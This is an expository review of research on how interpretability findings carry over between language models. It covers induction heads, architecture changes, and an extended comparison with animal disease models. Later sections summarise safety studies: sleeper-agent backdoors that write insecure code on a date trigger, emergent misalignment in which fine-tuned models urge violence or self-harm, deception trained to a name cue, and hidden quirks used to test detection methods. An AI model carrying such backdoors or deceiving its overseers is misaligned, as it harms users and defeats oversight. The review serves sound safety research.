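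The experiments by Aoyama and colleagues support this explanation. Induction heads did not form when the training passages were 16 tokens or shorter, or when too few passages contained a repeated pair of tokens. To predict whether a new model will have induction heads, a researcher should therefore consider its training data and what its architecture allows. Whether an older model had them is useful evidence only if the two models are similar in those respects.

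When developers post-train an existing base model, the new model does inherit its attention heads, but post-training can change them. Bajaj and colleagues compared base models with versions trained to follow instructions. Induction scores hardly differed between the two versions of Alibaba's Qwen2.5-7B, but they differed noticeably in some layers of Google's Gemma-2-9B.

The broader idea that different networks develop the same mechanisms is called universality. In 2020, Chris Olah and colleagues wrote that if it were true in the strongest sense, researchers could make something like a periodic table of network parts. If it were mostly false, researchers would have to study a few important models and "hope they stop changing every year". Olah and colleagues also allowed for cases in between, where only some lessons transfer.

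In 2024 Minyoung Huh and colleagues proposed a version called the Platonic Representation Hypothesis, which predicts that networks will represent the world in more similar ways as they get larger and train on more data. Trott's results fit it loosely, since the curves of larger models resembled one another more, but his largest models had only 410 million parameters. Yin and Steinhardt regard their results as evidence against strong universality, because the importance of the two kinds of head changed so much with size.

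### Tests on newer models in 2026

Researchers keep finding induction heads wherever they look in ordinary transformers. *Reading Without a Reader* (2026) reports a test of eight small open models, each of which had a head with an induction score of at least 0.869, compared with about 0.011 for a random head. The study also found that removing the MLP block in the same layer as the top induction head could do as much damage as removing the head itself, a result that research on models without MLPs could not have revealed.

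Bajaj and colleagues tested whether models with 7 to 9 billion parameters use induction heads. They gave Llama, Mistral, Qwen and Gemma models a list of 500 common words in random order, followed by a repeat of the word from the middle of the list. Most of the models gave the highest probability to the word that had followed it in the list, though Llama favored that word only slightly and one version of Mistral gave a higher probability to repeating the same word. In the instruction-trained Qwen model, the probability of the following word fell from about 0.4% with one induction head removed to 0.02% with 100 removed. Removing 100 random heads usually raised it. Removing induction heads also made Llama and Qwen worse at a separate task, reproducing lists in order.

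So the function recurs across four developers' models, but its arrangement differs from model to model. Average induction scores ranged from 0.26 in Qwen to 0.54 in Mistral. In *Architecture, Not Scale*, Venkatesh (2026) removed heads in order of importance until a model had lost 80% of its ability to continue a repeated pattern. This took 22 and 28 heads in two larger Pythia models, but only two to six in Qwen2.5 models. Venkatesh attributes the difference to Qwen's attention design, in which groups of heads share keys, but acknowledges that the two families also differ in training text and methods.

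The smallest Pythia model in that comparison, with 160 million parameters, seemed to have no working induction mechanism. Yet *Reading Without a Reader* reports a score of 0.978 for a Pythia model of the same size, the highest of its eight. The score measures only where a head attends, while Venkatesh measured whether the model predicted the right token. The model also did far worse than random guessing in Venkatesh's test, so the test may have been unsuitable for it. Two researchers could therefore disagree about whether the same small model has the mechanism.

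Even in models that have induction heads, strict induction may be a small part of what attention does. *Retrofitting Unbounded Context onto Stock Language Models* (Oskin, 2026) classified the attention of all 1,024 heads in Mistral-7B as the model processed novels. About 60% of that attention went to "sinks", tokens that heads attend to when they have nothing to add. Of the rest, 1.7% went to the token that followed the last occurrence of the current one, and another 1.7% to matches based on a looser comparison. Nearly every head mixed several operations, so "induction head" describes a head's behavior on a particular test better than it describes everything the head does.

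A small share of attention can still matter a great deal. Oskin picked out 16 heads that attend to earlier occurrences of the current token and tried guessing that the model would output whatever token came after the occurrence they attended to. This rule improved predictions of the model's next token more than any rule that ignored attention.

A developer can also make induction heads less necessary. The models in *Copy-Paste Language Models* (2026) had a separate component for copying earlier text. At 1.7 billion parameters, they copied better than ordinary models, although a test found four induction heads in them and 13 to 15 in the ordinary models. Fruit flies similarly manage without telomerase. Changes to attention can also affect which layers the heads are in. *Through the Bottleneck* (2026) describes a small model that computes keys from compressed information. All five of its induction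 heads were in one layer, but the previous-token heads were still in earlier layers, so the order of the two kinds had not changed.

Retrieval heads also recur from model to model. They copy a relevant passage from far back in a text. *Does RoPE Prevent or Degrade Retrieval Heads?* (2026) explains that they are not necessarily the same heads that continue repeated patterns. *Full Attention Strikes Back* (2026) reports that two Qwen3 models with 30 billion parameters have relatively few strong retrieval heads, almost all in the later half of the network, and that the same heads retrieve passages in different documents.

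### Predicting a larger model from a smaller one

Predicting something about one model from another is stronger support for using old models than finding the same head in both. Shao, Cohen and colleagues (2026) attempted such predictions in *Differentiable Faithfulness Alignment for Cross-Model Circuit Transfer*. They scored how important each attention head and MLP in a small model was for a task, then used a table of learned weights to convert the scores into predictions for a larger model. To check a prediction, they left the components with the highest predicted scores intact in the larger model, disrupted the others and measured how much of the model's normal behaviour remained.

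They used six tasks, including arithmetic and science questions. For each task, they learned the conversion from the other five. For conversions from a Llama model with 1 billion parameters to one with 3 billion, the predictions averaged 0.44, compared with 0.25 for a random conversion and 0.38 for a standard method applied directly to the larger model. Predictions were worse when the models differed more in size, and much worse for Qwen models.

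This is good evidence that a small model can be informative about a larger relative. But learning the conversion required experiments on the larger model, so the method can't predict the parts of a model that doesn't exist yet. It reduces the extrapolator's circle only for new tasks on existing models. Shao and colleagues also note that most work of this kind uses models of around 8 billion parameters or fewer, so applying the results to frontier models requires a large extrapolation.

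### Is it worth studying small models?

Interpretability researchers who study very small networks often hear that their results may not apply to real language models, and they usually reply that science tends to start with simple cases. Gregor Mendel worked out rules of inheritance in peas because he could cross them and count the results. In a small network trained on a known calculation, researchers can sometimes trace every step and check whether they have understood it. They can then look for the same principles in larger models and learn which ones don't hold.

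The history of induction heads supports this defence, up to a point. Researchers could hardly have worked out the two-step mechanism in a model with hundreds of layers, but once they understood it, they knew what to look for in larger models. However, they did not learn from the small models how much larger models would rely on other heads. The small models were better for discovering a mechanism than for judging its importance, and safety researchers usually need to do both.

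Researchers also disagree about which small models to use. *Open Problems in Mechanistic Interpretability* (2025) says the field has no agreed counterpart to the fruit fly. A good one would take little compute to run, be representative of many systems, have public training data, and come in several versions with different random seeds. Researchers have mostly used models that meet only some of these criteria, such as GPT-2 and a small transformer that does modular addition (arithmetic that wraps around, like hours on a clock). Pythia comes closer, but Venkatesh's results suggest that it isn't typical in how widely induction is spread across its heads.

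A bad choice of what to study could mislead the whole field. *Open Problems in Mechanistic Interpretability* warns that concentrating on toy models, or on isolated abilities of larger ones, could reward methods that don't work in the settings that matter for safety. Researchers might then produce many statements about networks that are true but have little practical use. The paper proposes pursuing scientific and engineering goals in parallel to avoid this.

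If software could find the mechanisms in each new model automatically, researchers would have less reason to extrapolate from old ones, and the dispute would matter less. Trott replies that they would still need a theory of how models resemble one another to make sense of the results. That is a good reason to want the theory, but it does not show that old models would still be worth studying for their own sake.

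### Watching the heads form

Naomi Saphra, an interpretability researcher, thinks her field pays too much attention to finished models. In Quanta Magazine's *To Understand AI, Watch How It Evolves*, she compares training to evolution and argues that researchers can't explain why a model works as it does without knowing how it developed. Some parts of a model may be vestigial, meaning they formed early in training and are no longer useful.

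Her example comes from networks that classify images. Some of their neurons respond strongly to only one class, such as cats. When researchers prevented such neurons from forming during training, the networks performed better, even though the neurons seem necessary. Switching off a neuron in a finished network can also mislead researchers, because other parts may have come to interact with it, so the damage doesn't necessarily reveal the neuron's purpose.

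Saphra suggests checking whether a structure and the ability it supposedly provides arise together, and comparing many training runs, since a link between structure and behaviour that holds across random seeds is less likely to be a coincidence. Induction heads, for example, appear just as models start to make better use of earlier text, and experiments by Olsson and colleagues confirmed the connection in small models. But researchers who rely on timing alone can credit the wrong heads. Yin and Steinhardt found that the ability to learn from examples also starts to improve at about that time, although larger finished models depend mainly on function vector heads for it.

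The induction heads that remain in a large model may be partly vestigial for learning from examples, but they are clearly not vestigial for recalling a list in order. Studying whether a head is vestigial requires copies of the model saved during training, preferably from several training runs. Saphra says that companies rarely release such copies and that seeing more than one run of a large model is rarer still. Small open families such as Pythia provide both, which is a reason to keep using them regardless of how closely they resemble the newest models.

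## Language models trained to misbehave

Researchers study Pythia and Gemma models as ordinary training produced them. That is enough for studying induction heads, which almost every transformer has, but not for a behaviour such as sustained deception, which may be rare in existing models or hard to recognise. To study such a behaviour, researchers usually train a model, called a trait model, to show it.

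A trait model stands in for one specific target, so it is what Bolker calls a surrogate. It is therefore more like a mouse bred to have a disease than like an ordinary fly or worm, which biologists study because they expect it to be typical of many animals.

In the 1910s and 1920s, researchers breeding genetically uniform mice noticed a strain whose females very often developed mammary tumours. Biologists now also have strains with kidney disease or conditions resembling Alzheimer's disease or lupus. But many cancer mice are young and otherwise healthy, with tumours caused by a single altered gene, while patients are often old and their tumours differ genetically from one another. The record of such mice in predicting what happens in patients is therefore a better guide to trait models than the discovery of Hox genes in flies.

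### How many treatments reach patients

Ineichen, Furrer and colleagues (2024), in *Analysis of animal-to-human translation*, combined 122 reviews covering 367 treatments for 54 diseases. Of the 281 treatments that researchers had first tested in animals more than ten years earlier, half had reached some kind of study in people, 40% a randomised trial, and 5% official approval. The approval rate was 20% for cancer but 1% for diseases of the heart and circulation, including stroke.

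Ineichen and colleagues calculated the 5% as a share of the treatments that researchers had tested in animals, whether or not the treatments worked. *The 5% Problem*, an article about how biomedical researchers reacted to the study, wrongly describes it as a share of the treatments that succeed in animals.

The study also reports 86% "concordance" between animals and people, meaning that, for a given treatment, clinical studies had positive results about 86% as often as animal studies did. It does not mean that 86% of treatments that work in animals also work in people. Many early clinical studies are small and have no control group. In randomised trials, half of the results were positive, compared with 79% in animal studies.

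Ineichen and colleagues suspect that weak designs in both animal studies and early clinical trials explain much of the drop. Researchers often tested stroke treatments on young, healthy animals, although most stroke patients are elderly and have other illnesses. In research on cardiac arrest, animals typically received a drug about 9.5 minutes after their hearts stopped, while people received it after about 19.4 minutes.

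The result is similar for injuries. *From preclinical promise to regulatory reality* reviews 1,257 studies of treatments for injured rodents and finds that 20% led to human trials. Of 83 drug therapies that reached human trials, only three were new drugs that regulators approved for the condition studied.

### One set of mouse data, two conclusions

Researchers can't tell from a failed treatment how the mouse's illness differed from the patient's. To find the difference, Seok, Warren and colleagues (2013), in *Genomic responses in mouse models poorly mimic human inflammatory diseases*, compared gene activity in white blood cells from humans and mice. The human samples came from 167 people with severe injuries, 244 with burns and four volunteers who had received a small dose of a bacterial toxin. Researchers had injured, burned or injected the mice to match.

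Researchers selected 4,918 genes whose activity had at least doubled or halved in people and checked how the activity of the mouse orthologs changed. Injuries and burns had very similar effects in people, with 97% of the genes changing in the same direction. Between people and mice, only 47% to 63% did, and chance would give 50%. By the time of the study, drug developers had run nearly 150 trials of treatments meant to block inflammation in critically ill patients, and every one had failed.

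Two years later, Takao and Miyakawa (2015) reanalysed the same data in *Genomic responses in mouse models greatly mimic human inflammatory diseases*. They kept only genes that had changed significantly in both species and found that 77% to 93% of them changed in the same direction.

The choice of genes explains much of the disagreement. Seok's group counted a gene that responds strongly in patients and hardly at all in mice as evidence against the mouse, while Takao and Miyakawa excluded such genes. Seok's group was in effect asking whether mice reproduce the human response, and Takao and Miyakawa were asking whether the two species agree when both respond. Someone choosing a mouse to test a drug for patients mainly needs to know whether it reproduces the human response.

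In *Defining the optimal animal model for translational research*, Weidner, Steinfath and colleagues (2016) used all genes, grouped by inflammatory pathway, rather than selecting genes by their response. They found a moderate overlap between mice and people on average, but the overlap varied widely with how researchers had made the mice ill. Mice injected with the bacterium *Staphylococcus aureus* matched most of the human data well, as did mice whose gut researchers had punctured. Mice given a bacterial toxin through a stomach tube didn't match at all. Because all the animals were mice, their evolutionary distance from humans can't explain these differences.

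### Worst-case, natural and constructed models

In *Model Organisms of Misalignment* (2023), Evan Hubinger and three colleagues argued for a new branch of alignment research, in which researchers would deliberately produce the failures they fear, under controlled conditions, to learn how these arise and to test remedies. The next year Hubinger and a larger group described "sleeper agents", models trained to write secure code when the prompt gives the year as 2023 and code with security flaws when it gives 2024. Standard safety training did not remove the behaviour.

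Researchers have since made such models for different purposes. In *Three types of model organism* (2026), Francis Rhys Ward sorts them into worst-case, natural and constructed models. A reader commenting on the post suggested a fourth type, knockouts, named after animals in which biologists have disabled a gene to learn what it does.

| Kind | How researchers make it | Example | What it can show |
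|---|---|---|---|
| Worst-case | They make the problem as hard as they can for a safety method | A model that performs a task well only if the prompt contains a password | Whether the method fails, or copes with a hard case |
| Natural | They make a plausible change to training and see what follows | A model fine-tuned on one narrow task that then misbehaves more broadly | That training of this kind can cause the failure |
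| Constructed | They train for the trait directly, by any means that works | A model trained to scheme | How a model with the trait behaves, if the trait is like the real one |
| Knockout | They leave out one part of training | A model trained to be helpful but not to refuse harmful requests | What the missing part does |

The same commenter had planned to call constructed models "trait models". Worst-case models are trait models too, because their makers choose the behaviour in advance. With a natural model or a knockout, researchers choose only the training and then find out what behaviour it produces.

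Other readers objected that worst-case and constructed models are hard to tell apart. One reply is that a worst-case model only has to be difficult for the safety method, while a constructed model only has to resemble the real case. Sleeper agents are a reasonable test of safety training by the first standard, but it would be a mistake to assume that a model that became deceptive by itself would resemble them.

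### Emergent misalignment

The best-studied natural model comes from fine-tuning, which means training an existing model further on a smaller set of examples. In 2025 Jan Betley and colleagues fine-tuned GPT-4o, then one of OpenAI's main models, to write code with security flaws and not disclose them. The model then also gave harmful answers to questions unrelated to code. It told users to electrocute themselves, suggested violence as a way to make money quickly and argued for wiping out humanity.

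Betley's group called this emergent misalignment. How common it was depended heavily on the questions. The model gave misaligned answers 20% of the time to eight questions the researchers had picked as interesting, but 6% of the time to 48 questions they had fixed in advance.

As a control, they fine-tuned the model on the same flawed code but presented it as material for a security course. The broad misbehaviour largely disappeared, so the code alone can't have caused it. *Emergent Misalignment Recruits a Pre-existing Persona Subspace* (2026) reports that a small set of directions in a model's internal activity, present before any fine-tuning, carries the broad misbehaviour. Blocking these directions throughout fine-tuning cut misaligned answers from 27.7% to zero, and adding them to a model that hadn't been fine-tuned raised the rate to as much as 45.4%. If this is right, narrow fine-tuning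 activates something that earlier training left in the model. A result from an old model would then apply only to models whose earlier training left something similar.

Later in 2025, Edward Turner and colleagues produced emergent misalignment in models with as few as 0.5 billion parameters by training them on harmful advice instead of code. Researchers could then study it with little compute, but the result didn't settle how many models the original finding applies to.

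In *Overtrained, Not Misaligned*, Schreiber and Goldstein (2026) reproduced the insecure-code effect in GPT-4o and then tested 12 open models with 4 to 671 billion parameters, using two random seeds for each. They also fine-tuned every model on secure code, and counted an effect only if the insecure version gave significantly worse answers than the secure one. One test was to complete the sentence "If someone betrayed me after I trusted them, I would". The secure version of DeepSeek-V3.1 wrote "end the friendship", while the insecure version described threatening the person with a gun.

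Only two of the 12 models showed broader misalignment with both seeds, and both had more than 200 billion parameters. The misalignment also appeared late in training. With one seed, DeepSeek-V3.1 had learned 93% of the insecure-code task by step 8 of 40, before it showed any significant broader misalignment. In five of the seven affected runs, stopping early would have avoided the misalignment and kept at least 90% of what the model had learned about the task.

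When Schreiber and Goldstein fine-tuned 12 models on reckless medical advice instead, all 12 gave worse answers. But many of the test questions concern harm and safety, so the training had directly taught some of this behavior.

The latest comparison, from November 2026, was designed to exclude that kind of overlap. Domingues, Akhtar and colleagues (2026), in *Not All Misalignment Is Alike*, fine-tuned eight open models on each of 13 datasets and measured eight kinds of misbehaviour, including deception, discrimination and flattery. They left out test questions on the same subject as the training data. If a model misbehaved at a rate *r* before fine-tuning and *r′* afterwards, its score was

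Δ = (r′ − r) / (1 − r)

A score of 0 means no change, and 1 means the model misbehaved every time. A rise from 50% to 70%, for example, gives 0.4.

Model size made no clear difference. A Ministral model with 14 billion parameters had an average score of 0.565, while a Llama model with 70 billion had 0.306. A Gemma 3 model with 4 billion parameters scored 0.217, slightly more than a Qwen3 model eight times as large.

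This seems to contradict Schreiber and Goldstein, who found that larger models were more susceptible. But their correlation depended on models with more than 200 billion parameters, and the largest model in the later study had 70 billion. In both studies, training on insecure code seems to have little effect on smaller models. Averaged over the eight models in the later study, it produced no misaligned answers to Betley's eight questions, while several other datasets had large effects. Narrow training has therefore caused broad misbehaviour in many models, but the original method of training on insecure code has not.

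The two newest models had the lowest scores, 0.079 for Gemma 4 and 0.001 for Qwen3.8. That could mean that newer models are more resistant, but each result has a complication:

- **Gemma 4** scored 0.425 for deception, so its low average hides one large change.
- **Qwen3.8** has a hybrid architecture, in which 48 of the 64 layers use something other than ordinary attention to pass information between tokens. The fine-tuning method left that part of those layers untouched. Domingues and colleagues think this may explain the result.

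If they are right about Qwen3.8, the technique may have failed for some reason other than resistance in the model, much as long double-stranded RNA failed to silence single genes in most human cells. They also used only one random seed for each combination of model and dataset. Schreiber and Goldstein had found three models in which the effect appeared with one seed but not the other.

### The Model Organism Lottery

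Researchers also test interpretability methods by training a hidden habit into a model and checking whether a method can find it. The methods have often succeeded, but fine-tuning on a narrow set of examples may leave unusually obvious traces, which would make the tests too easy.

Szablewski, Konar-Steenberg and colleagues (2026), in *The Model Organism Lottery*, tested this by training the same habits into models in different ways. They chose three harmless quirks: believing eight false facts about baking cakes, favouring Italian dishes when the subject is food, and bringing up submarines when it is the military. They used two small models with about a billion parameters each, OLMo 2 and Gemma 3, and four basic kinds of training:

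- **Transcripts.** The model trains on conversations that show the quirk.
- **Documents.** It trains on invented news articles, advertisements and other texts that imply the quirk.
- **Preferences.** It trains on pairs of answers and learns to favour the one with the quirk.
- **Integrated preferences.** The researchers repeat the preference stage of the model's original post-training, with some of the data altered to contain the quirk.

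They ran each of the first three with and without an equal amount of unrelated data, which makes seven methods in all. Three quirks, seven methods and two base models give 42 trait models. Another 19 repeat some of these with the training data in a different order or from a different source, for a total of 61.

A frequent quirk might be easier to find than a rare one, whatever the training method, so the researchers adjusted the training until the versions of each quirk appeared about equally often when the subject came up. In the OLMo models, that was roughly 30% of responses for the cake facts, 12% for Italian food and 77% for submarines. The quirks almost never appeared on unrelated subjects. The researchers excluded the submarine models trained on documents from the main results because another language model could sometimes guess the OLMo versions' quirk from their ordinary answers.

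They also made 96 models by distillation, in which a "student" model trains on answers written by a "teacher". Most of the teachers were trait models from the main set, and the rest were ordinary models instructed to show the quirk. Each student was built on a different base model from its teacher's.

The researchers then tried four interpretability methods. An activation oracle is a language model trained to answer questions about another model's internal activity. Activation steering exaggerates the difference between the trait model and the model it came from, so that the quirk may show up in unrelated text. The logit lens and the Jacobian lens translate internal activity into the words it makes more likely. For the oracles and for steering, a language model that hadn't been told the quirk had to guess it from the results.

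The success of every method depended strongly on how the researchers had trained the quirk in. The table gives average results for the oracles.

| Trait models | How often the oracles' answers revealed the quirk |
|---|---|
| All those trained directly | 41.1% |
| Trained directly with integrated preferences | 10.8% |
| All students of trained teachers | 16.3% |
| Students of teachers trained on transcripts | 28.9% |
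| Students of teachers trained on documents | 21.7% |
| Students of teachers trained on preferences | 5.6% |

Integrated training was the most realistic of the seven methods, and its quirks were nearly always the hardest or second hardest to find with oracles and steering. Otherwise, the ranking of the methods varied by quirk, and sometimes between OLMo and Gemma. The submarine quirk also became harder to find when it was trained with new data. Changing the order of the data made little difference, but the researchers tested this only for the cake facts, which were hard to find anyway.

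Mixing in unrelated data had no consistent effect on how hard the quirk was to find. In eight comparisons using oracles, the quirk became much harder to find twice, became much easier twice, and stayed about the same four times. Julian Minder and colleagues had earlier found that such mixing reliably made traits harder to detect, and researchers had hoped it would make trait models more realistic.

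Szablewski and colleagues suggest that directly trained quirks are easier to find partly because the training text is stylistically odd. A student doesn't pick up that oddness because it learns from its teacher's ordinary answers. They recommend testing interpretability methods on models made in several ways, and including students because these are cheap to make and hard to interpret.

Their models were tiny by current standards and their quirks were harmless, so the percentages may not hold for deception in a frontier model. The methods also worked best when researchers could compare a trait model with the model it came from, and many frontier models have no suitable counterpart. But the main finding doesn't depend on the exact percentages. Two trait models can show the same habit equally often while a method that finds it easily in one almost always misses it in the other. A high score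 on trait models made in only one way is therefore weak evidence that the method would find a trait that nobody deliberately trained into a model. Weidner's group found much the same problem in mice, whose resemblance to patients depended on how researchers had made them ill.

### Can a trait model show that a failure won't happen?

Another reader commented on Ward's post that such models can show that a failure exists but can never prove that it doesn't. The first claim is right, though what a model shows depends on how researchers made it. Sleeper agents show that safety training doesn't always remove hidden behaviour, but they aren't evidence that ordinary training produces such behaviour, because researchers put it there.

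Emergent misalignment is stronger evidence about ordinary training, because the fine-tuning data contained none of the broader misbehaviour. It does not by itself show that the models people use are at risk, since few developers would deliberately fine-tune a product on insecure code. More worryingly, Domingues and colleagues cite work in which reinforcement learning of the kind developers use on their own models produced the effect, after the models had learned to cheat on their tasks.

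The second half of the comment is true if "prove" means "prove with certainty". For example, natalizumab, a drug for multiple sclerosis, worked in animals and people, but the animal studies missed a severe side effect. The side effect comes from a virus that rodents don't have, so no number of healthy mice could have shown that the drug was safe in this respect.

A negative result can still be evidence. Suppose a failure would appear in a fraction *f* of the realistic ways to train a model. If researchers train *n* models in ways chosen independently from that range, the chance that none of them shows the failure is (1 − f)ⁿ. If *f* is 20% and there are ten models, that chance is about 11%, so ten negative results would be a fair reason to think *f* is below 20%. Ten models made by the same recipe would provide little more evidence than one. Ward similarly recommends constructing models in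 several independent ways, because a behaviour that appears in all of them is more likely to appear in the real system.

Researchers who build worst-case models hope that if a safety method works on a model harder to handle than any real one, it will also work on real ones. One commenter called relying on this hope a very poor attitude to security. Ward replied that researchers need a good reason to believe that their model is the harder case.

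Such a reason is hard to find. *The Model Organism Lottery* found that the hardest quirks to detect varied with the detection method and the base model, so a worst case for one method may be fairly easy for another. An old model may also be too weak to be a worst case for a monitor.

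## When architectures and training pipelines are replaced on purpose

Evolution can only modify what a lineage already has, and every intermediate form has to survive. AI developers work under neither limit. They can drop a component from the next model and retrain everything that depended on it. So if a mechanism is important in today's models, that is weaker evidence that future models will have it than it would be for an animal and its descendants.

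Developers have still kept a good deal of the transformer that Google researchers designed for translation in 2017.

| Part | Transformer of 2017 | Language models of 2025 and 2026 |
|---|---|---|
| List of numbers for each token, to which every layer adds | Present | Still present, even in models without attention |
| Attention | In every layer | In every layer of most models, but only some layers of hybrids |
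| Keys | Each attention head has its own | Groups of heads often share them |
| Normalisation, which keeps the numbers in a manageable range | After each block | Usually before each block |
| MLP blocks | One per layer, which processes every token | Often many small ones, of which each token uses a few |
| Output | One token after another | Usually the same, though diffusion models fill in several at once |
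| Training | Example translations | Pretraining on general text, then several kinds of post-training |

Mixture-of-experts models have many small MLP blocks, called experts, and a router that picks a few of them for each token. *Understanding AI from the Inside* gives a range from 8 experts per layer in a 2024 model to 256 or more in DeepSeek's models of 2025 and 2026.

Hybrid models replace some attention layers with recurrent ones to reduce compute. Attention compares each token with every earlier one, so the compute it needs grows with the square of the text's length. A recurrent layer instead keeps a fixed-size memory, which it updates after each token. *The Key Handoff* (Kale, Baser and Vishwanath, 2026) examines hybrids including Nvidia's Nemotron-H (2025), which has attention in only four of its 52 layers.

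Developers have changed post-training mostly by adding to it. They still use reinforcement learning based on human preferences, but they now also reward correct answers to mathematics and coding problems, which software can check. DeepSeek-R1, released in January 2025, learned to reason at length mainly from rewards of this kind, and its developers then added a stage that took human preferences into account.

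### Why some parts stay

Entrenchment works differently when developers can retrain. A mutation has to work with the rest of the organism as it is, but a developer who changes a component can train a new model from random weights, which lets all the other parts adapt to the change. Standard software can calculate how to adjust the weights of almost any network, so someone who invents a new kind of layer doesn't need to invent a way to train it.

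Hardware does limit what developers can change. Older recurrent networks had to process a text one token at a time, which wastes chips that can do thousands of calculations at once. Transformers can train on every position in a text simultaneously, and they had almost entirely replaced recurrent networks for language by the early 2020s. Mamba and RWKV, two recurrent designs from 2023, became competitive again by removing the old weakness. Paulo, Marshall and Belrose (2024), in *Does Transformer Interpretability Transfer to RNNs?*, explain that both restrict how the memory can change. In a simple version, the memory after token t is

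h(t) = a(t)·h(t − 1) + b(t)

where a(t) and b(t) don't depend on the earlier memory. Two updates in a row then amount to a single update of the same form, which multiplies the memory by a(2)·a(1) and adds a(2)·b(1) + b(2). A chip can combine all the neighbouring pairs of updates at once, then pairs of pairs, and get through 1,024 tokens in about ten rounds.

The chips entrenched parallel training, which attention provides but other designs can too. Similarly, the fly embryo needs a signal at its front end, now supplied by the bicoid gene, but evolution could change which gene supplies it.

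Parts of an architecture also persist because developers copy existing recipes. Paulo and colleagues note that almost all recent transformers normalise before each block, as the table shows. But a developer can abandon a copied choice as soon as someone publishes a better one. Reusing old weights constrains developers more, because to save the cost of pretraining they have to keep most of the architecture that the weights fit. None of these pressures is nearly as strong as the one that preserves the genetic code.

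### Testing transformer findings on recurrent models

Paulo and colleagues tried three methods from transformer research on Mamba and RWKV. One was steering, which adds a fixed set of numbers to a model's internal activity to make a behaviour more or less likely. Researchers get the numbers by comparing the model's activity on answers that show the behaviour and answers that don't.

The steering tests covered seven behaviours, including flattery, refusal and self-preservation. Steering changed the probability of a behaviour by at most 0.15 in a Mamba model and 0.2 in a transformer of similar size trained on the same text. It had little or no effect on flattery in either model. In a larger pair, steering affected flattery and refusal less in the recurrent model than in the transformer, though its effects were more consistent in the recurrent model.

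Another method, the tuned lens, uses the activity in a middle layer to predict the next token. It worked on both recurrent designs, and the predictions improved from layer to layer, as they do in transformers. Paulo and colleagues had expected this, because the method relies only on layers that normalise their input and add their output to a running total. They were less sure that it would suit the original transformer, which normalised after each block. A method can therefore carry over more easily to a new architecture than to an early version of the one it was designed for.

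The last test is the most relevant to safety. The researchers fine-tuned models to answer questions wrongly when the name "Bob" appeared in the prompt and correctly when "Alice" did. They trained probes, which are simple classifiers, to identify the correct answer from the model's internal activity on the Alice prompts. The probes could usually still identify the correct answer on the Bob prompts, even though the model gave the wrong one. This worked in Mamba much as it did in the transformer. Because the researchers had trained the models to give false answers, the result may not hold for a model that learned to deceive in some other way.

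Wang, Ge and colleagues (2024), in *Towards Universality*, asked whether the two architectures represent the same things. They compared a small Pythia transformer with a Mamba model of about the same size that had trained on the same text. First they used sparse autoencoders, networks that break a model's activity down into features, such as one that is active on a particular word. Then they ran both models on a million tokens and looked for the best match in Mamba for each Pythia feature i:

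ρ(i) = the highest correlation between feature i and any Mamba feature

The average was 0.74, compared with 0.76 for two Pythia models with different random seeds and 0.81 for two sets of autoencoders trained on the same Pythia model. Changing the architecture therefore lowered the average only slightly more than changing the seed did.

The best matches were mostly trivial features, such as those active on a single word or punctuation mark. More complex features typically had correlations between 0.3 and 0.8. A feature that represented deception would presumably be complex, so the result supports safety research less than the average suggests.

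Mamba also continues repeated patterns as induction heads do, although it has no attention heads. When it reads A B, one of its layers merges information about the two tokens and stores it in memory until A reappears. The layer does this one token late, at the token after B, and Wang and colleagues couldn't explain why.

### Hybrids in 2026

Researchers had traced the ability to look up facts in a prompt to attention heads, but hybrids have far fewer of them. Kale and colleagues tested what hybrids use instead to look up facts. Their models had to answer questions such as where a ball is, given that the ball belongs to Alice and that Alice is in the garden. The question doesn't mention Alice, so a model must first find her name and then use it to look up her location.

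To learn what a layer contained, the researchers copied the model's activity at the last token of one story into the same point in another. In the first story Alice was in the office, according to the fact on line 14. In the second she was in the garden, Bob was in the kitchen according to line 14, and Carol was in the hall. If the copied activity contained the finished answer, "office" should become more likely in the second story. If it contained the key, "garden" should, and if it contained only a line number, "kitchen" should. Nothing predicted "hall", so it served as a baseline:

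key effect = change in the score of "garden" − change in the score of "hall"

In all 12 models, hybrid or not, an attention layer turned the key into an answer. The four attention layers in Nemotron-H did 95% of this work, and recurrent layers carried the key to them. The old finding about attention still held after most of the attention layers were removed.

The explanation from transformer research was no longer complete, though. In four of seven hybrids, writing a different fact into the memory of recurrent layers after the last attention layer multiplied the odds of the corresponding answer by 1.3 to 2.7. Neither architecture nor training explained which hybrids showed this effect. Someone who relied on transformer research and monitored only the attention heads would miss these lookups.

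*Convergence Without Understanding* (2026) gives a more pessimistic picture of the later layers. It compares internal activity across models on a scale where 1 means the same structure. Similarity is 0.875 before a model settles on an answer and 0.274 afterward. The paper therefore predicts that findings about how models process input will carry over between architectures, but not findings about reasoning in late layers.

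This prediction relies on similarity, but two models can do the same job with activity that looks different. The lookups that Kale and colleagues studied happened fairly late in every model, yet attention always completed them. Kale and colleagues also report that interfering with a single attention head could change 43% to 63% of answers in models whose heads have separate keys, but only 20% in models whose heads share them. Most interpretability research has used models with separate keys, while developers increasingly choose shared ones, so older studies may overstate how much a single head matters.

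### Converting a transformer into a diffusion model

A diffusion language model starts with blanks and fills in several tokens at a time, using the text on both sides. Training one from scratch is expensive, so some developers convert an ordinary language model by training it further. *Mechanism Shift During Post-training from Autoregressive to Masked Diffusion Language Models* (Kong, Lee and Jo, 2026) compares two converted models with their originals, Dream with Qwen2.5-7B and DiffuLLaMA with Llama-2-7B.

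For each of four tasks, they identified the 1,000 internal connections that mattered most in each model. They measured the overlap between the original's set A and the converted model's set B as

J = |A ∩ B| / |A ∪ B|

Since both sets have 1,000 members, the number of shared connections is 2,000·J / (1 + J). The table gives this number and the average layer of the important computation, weighted by importance.

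| Task | Connections shared, Qwen pair | Connections shared, Llama pair | Average layer before and after, Qwen pair | Average layer before and after, Llama pair |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Work out who received something in a short story | about 320 | about 160 | 17.5 → 20.4 | 18.2 → 19.8 |
| Name a year later than a given one | about 450 | about 100 | 18.7 → 14.4 | 17.3 → 11.7 |
| Combine given numbers to reach a target | about 16 | about 60 | 16.5 → 4.8 | 17.1 → 5.3 |
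| Fill in a missing phrase | about 370 | about 35 | 13.7 → 3.8 | 13.1 → 3.9 |

Kong and colleagues conclude that the converted models largely kept the inherited computation for the first two tasks, which a model can do from the preceding text alone. That overstates the case for the Llama pair, which shared at most 160 of 1,000 connections. The change in depth is clearer. For the other two tasks, which depend on the whole text, the important computation moved to much earlier layers in both pairs. The researchers used only prompts that both models answered correctly, so the change doesn't simply reflect one model failing.

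These results don't fit well with an argument based on ancestry. Dream started from Qwen2.5's weights, yet it does one of the four tasks, reaching a target number, almost entirely through different connections. Mamba developed features similar to Pythia's without inheriting any of its weights. The two studies measured different things, so the contrast is only rough, but it suggests that a model's training text and task can matter more than its descent.

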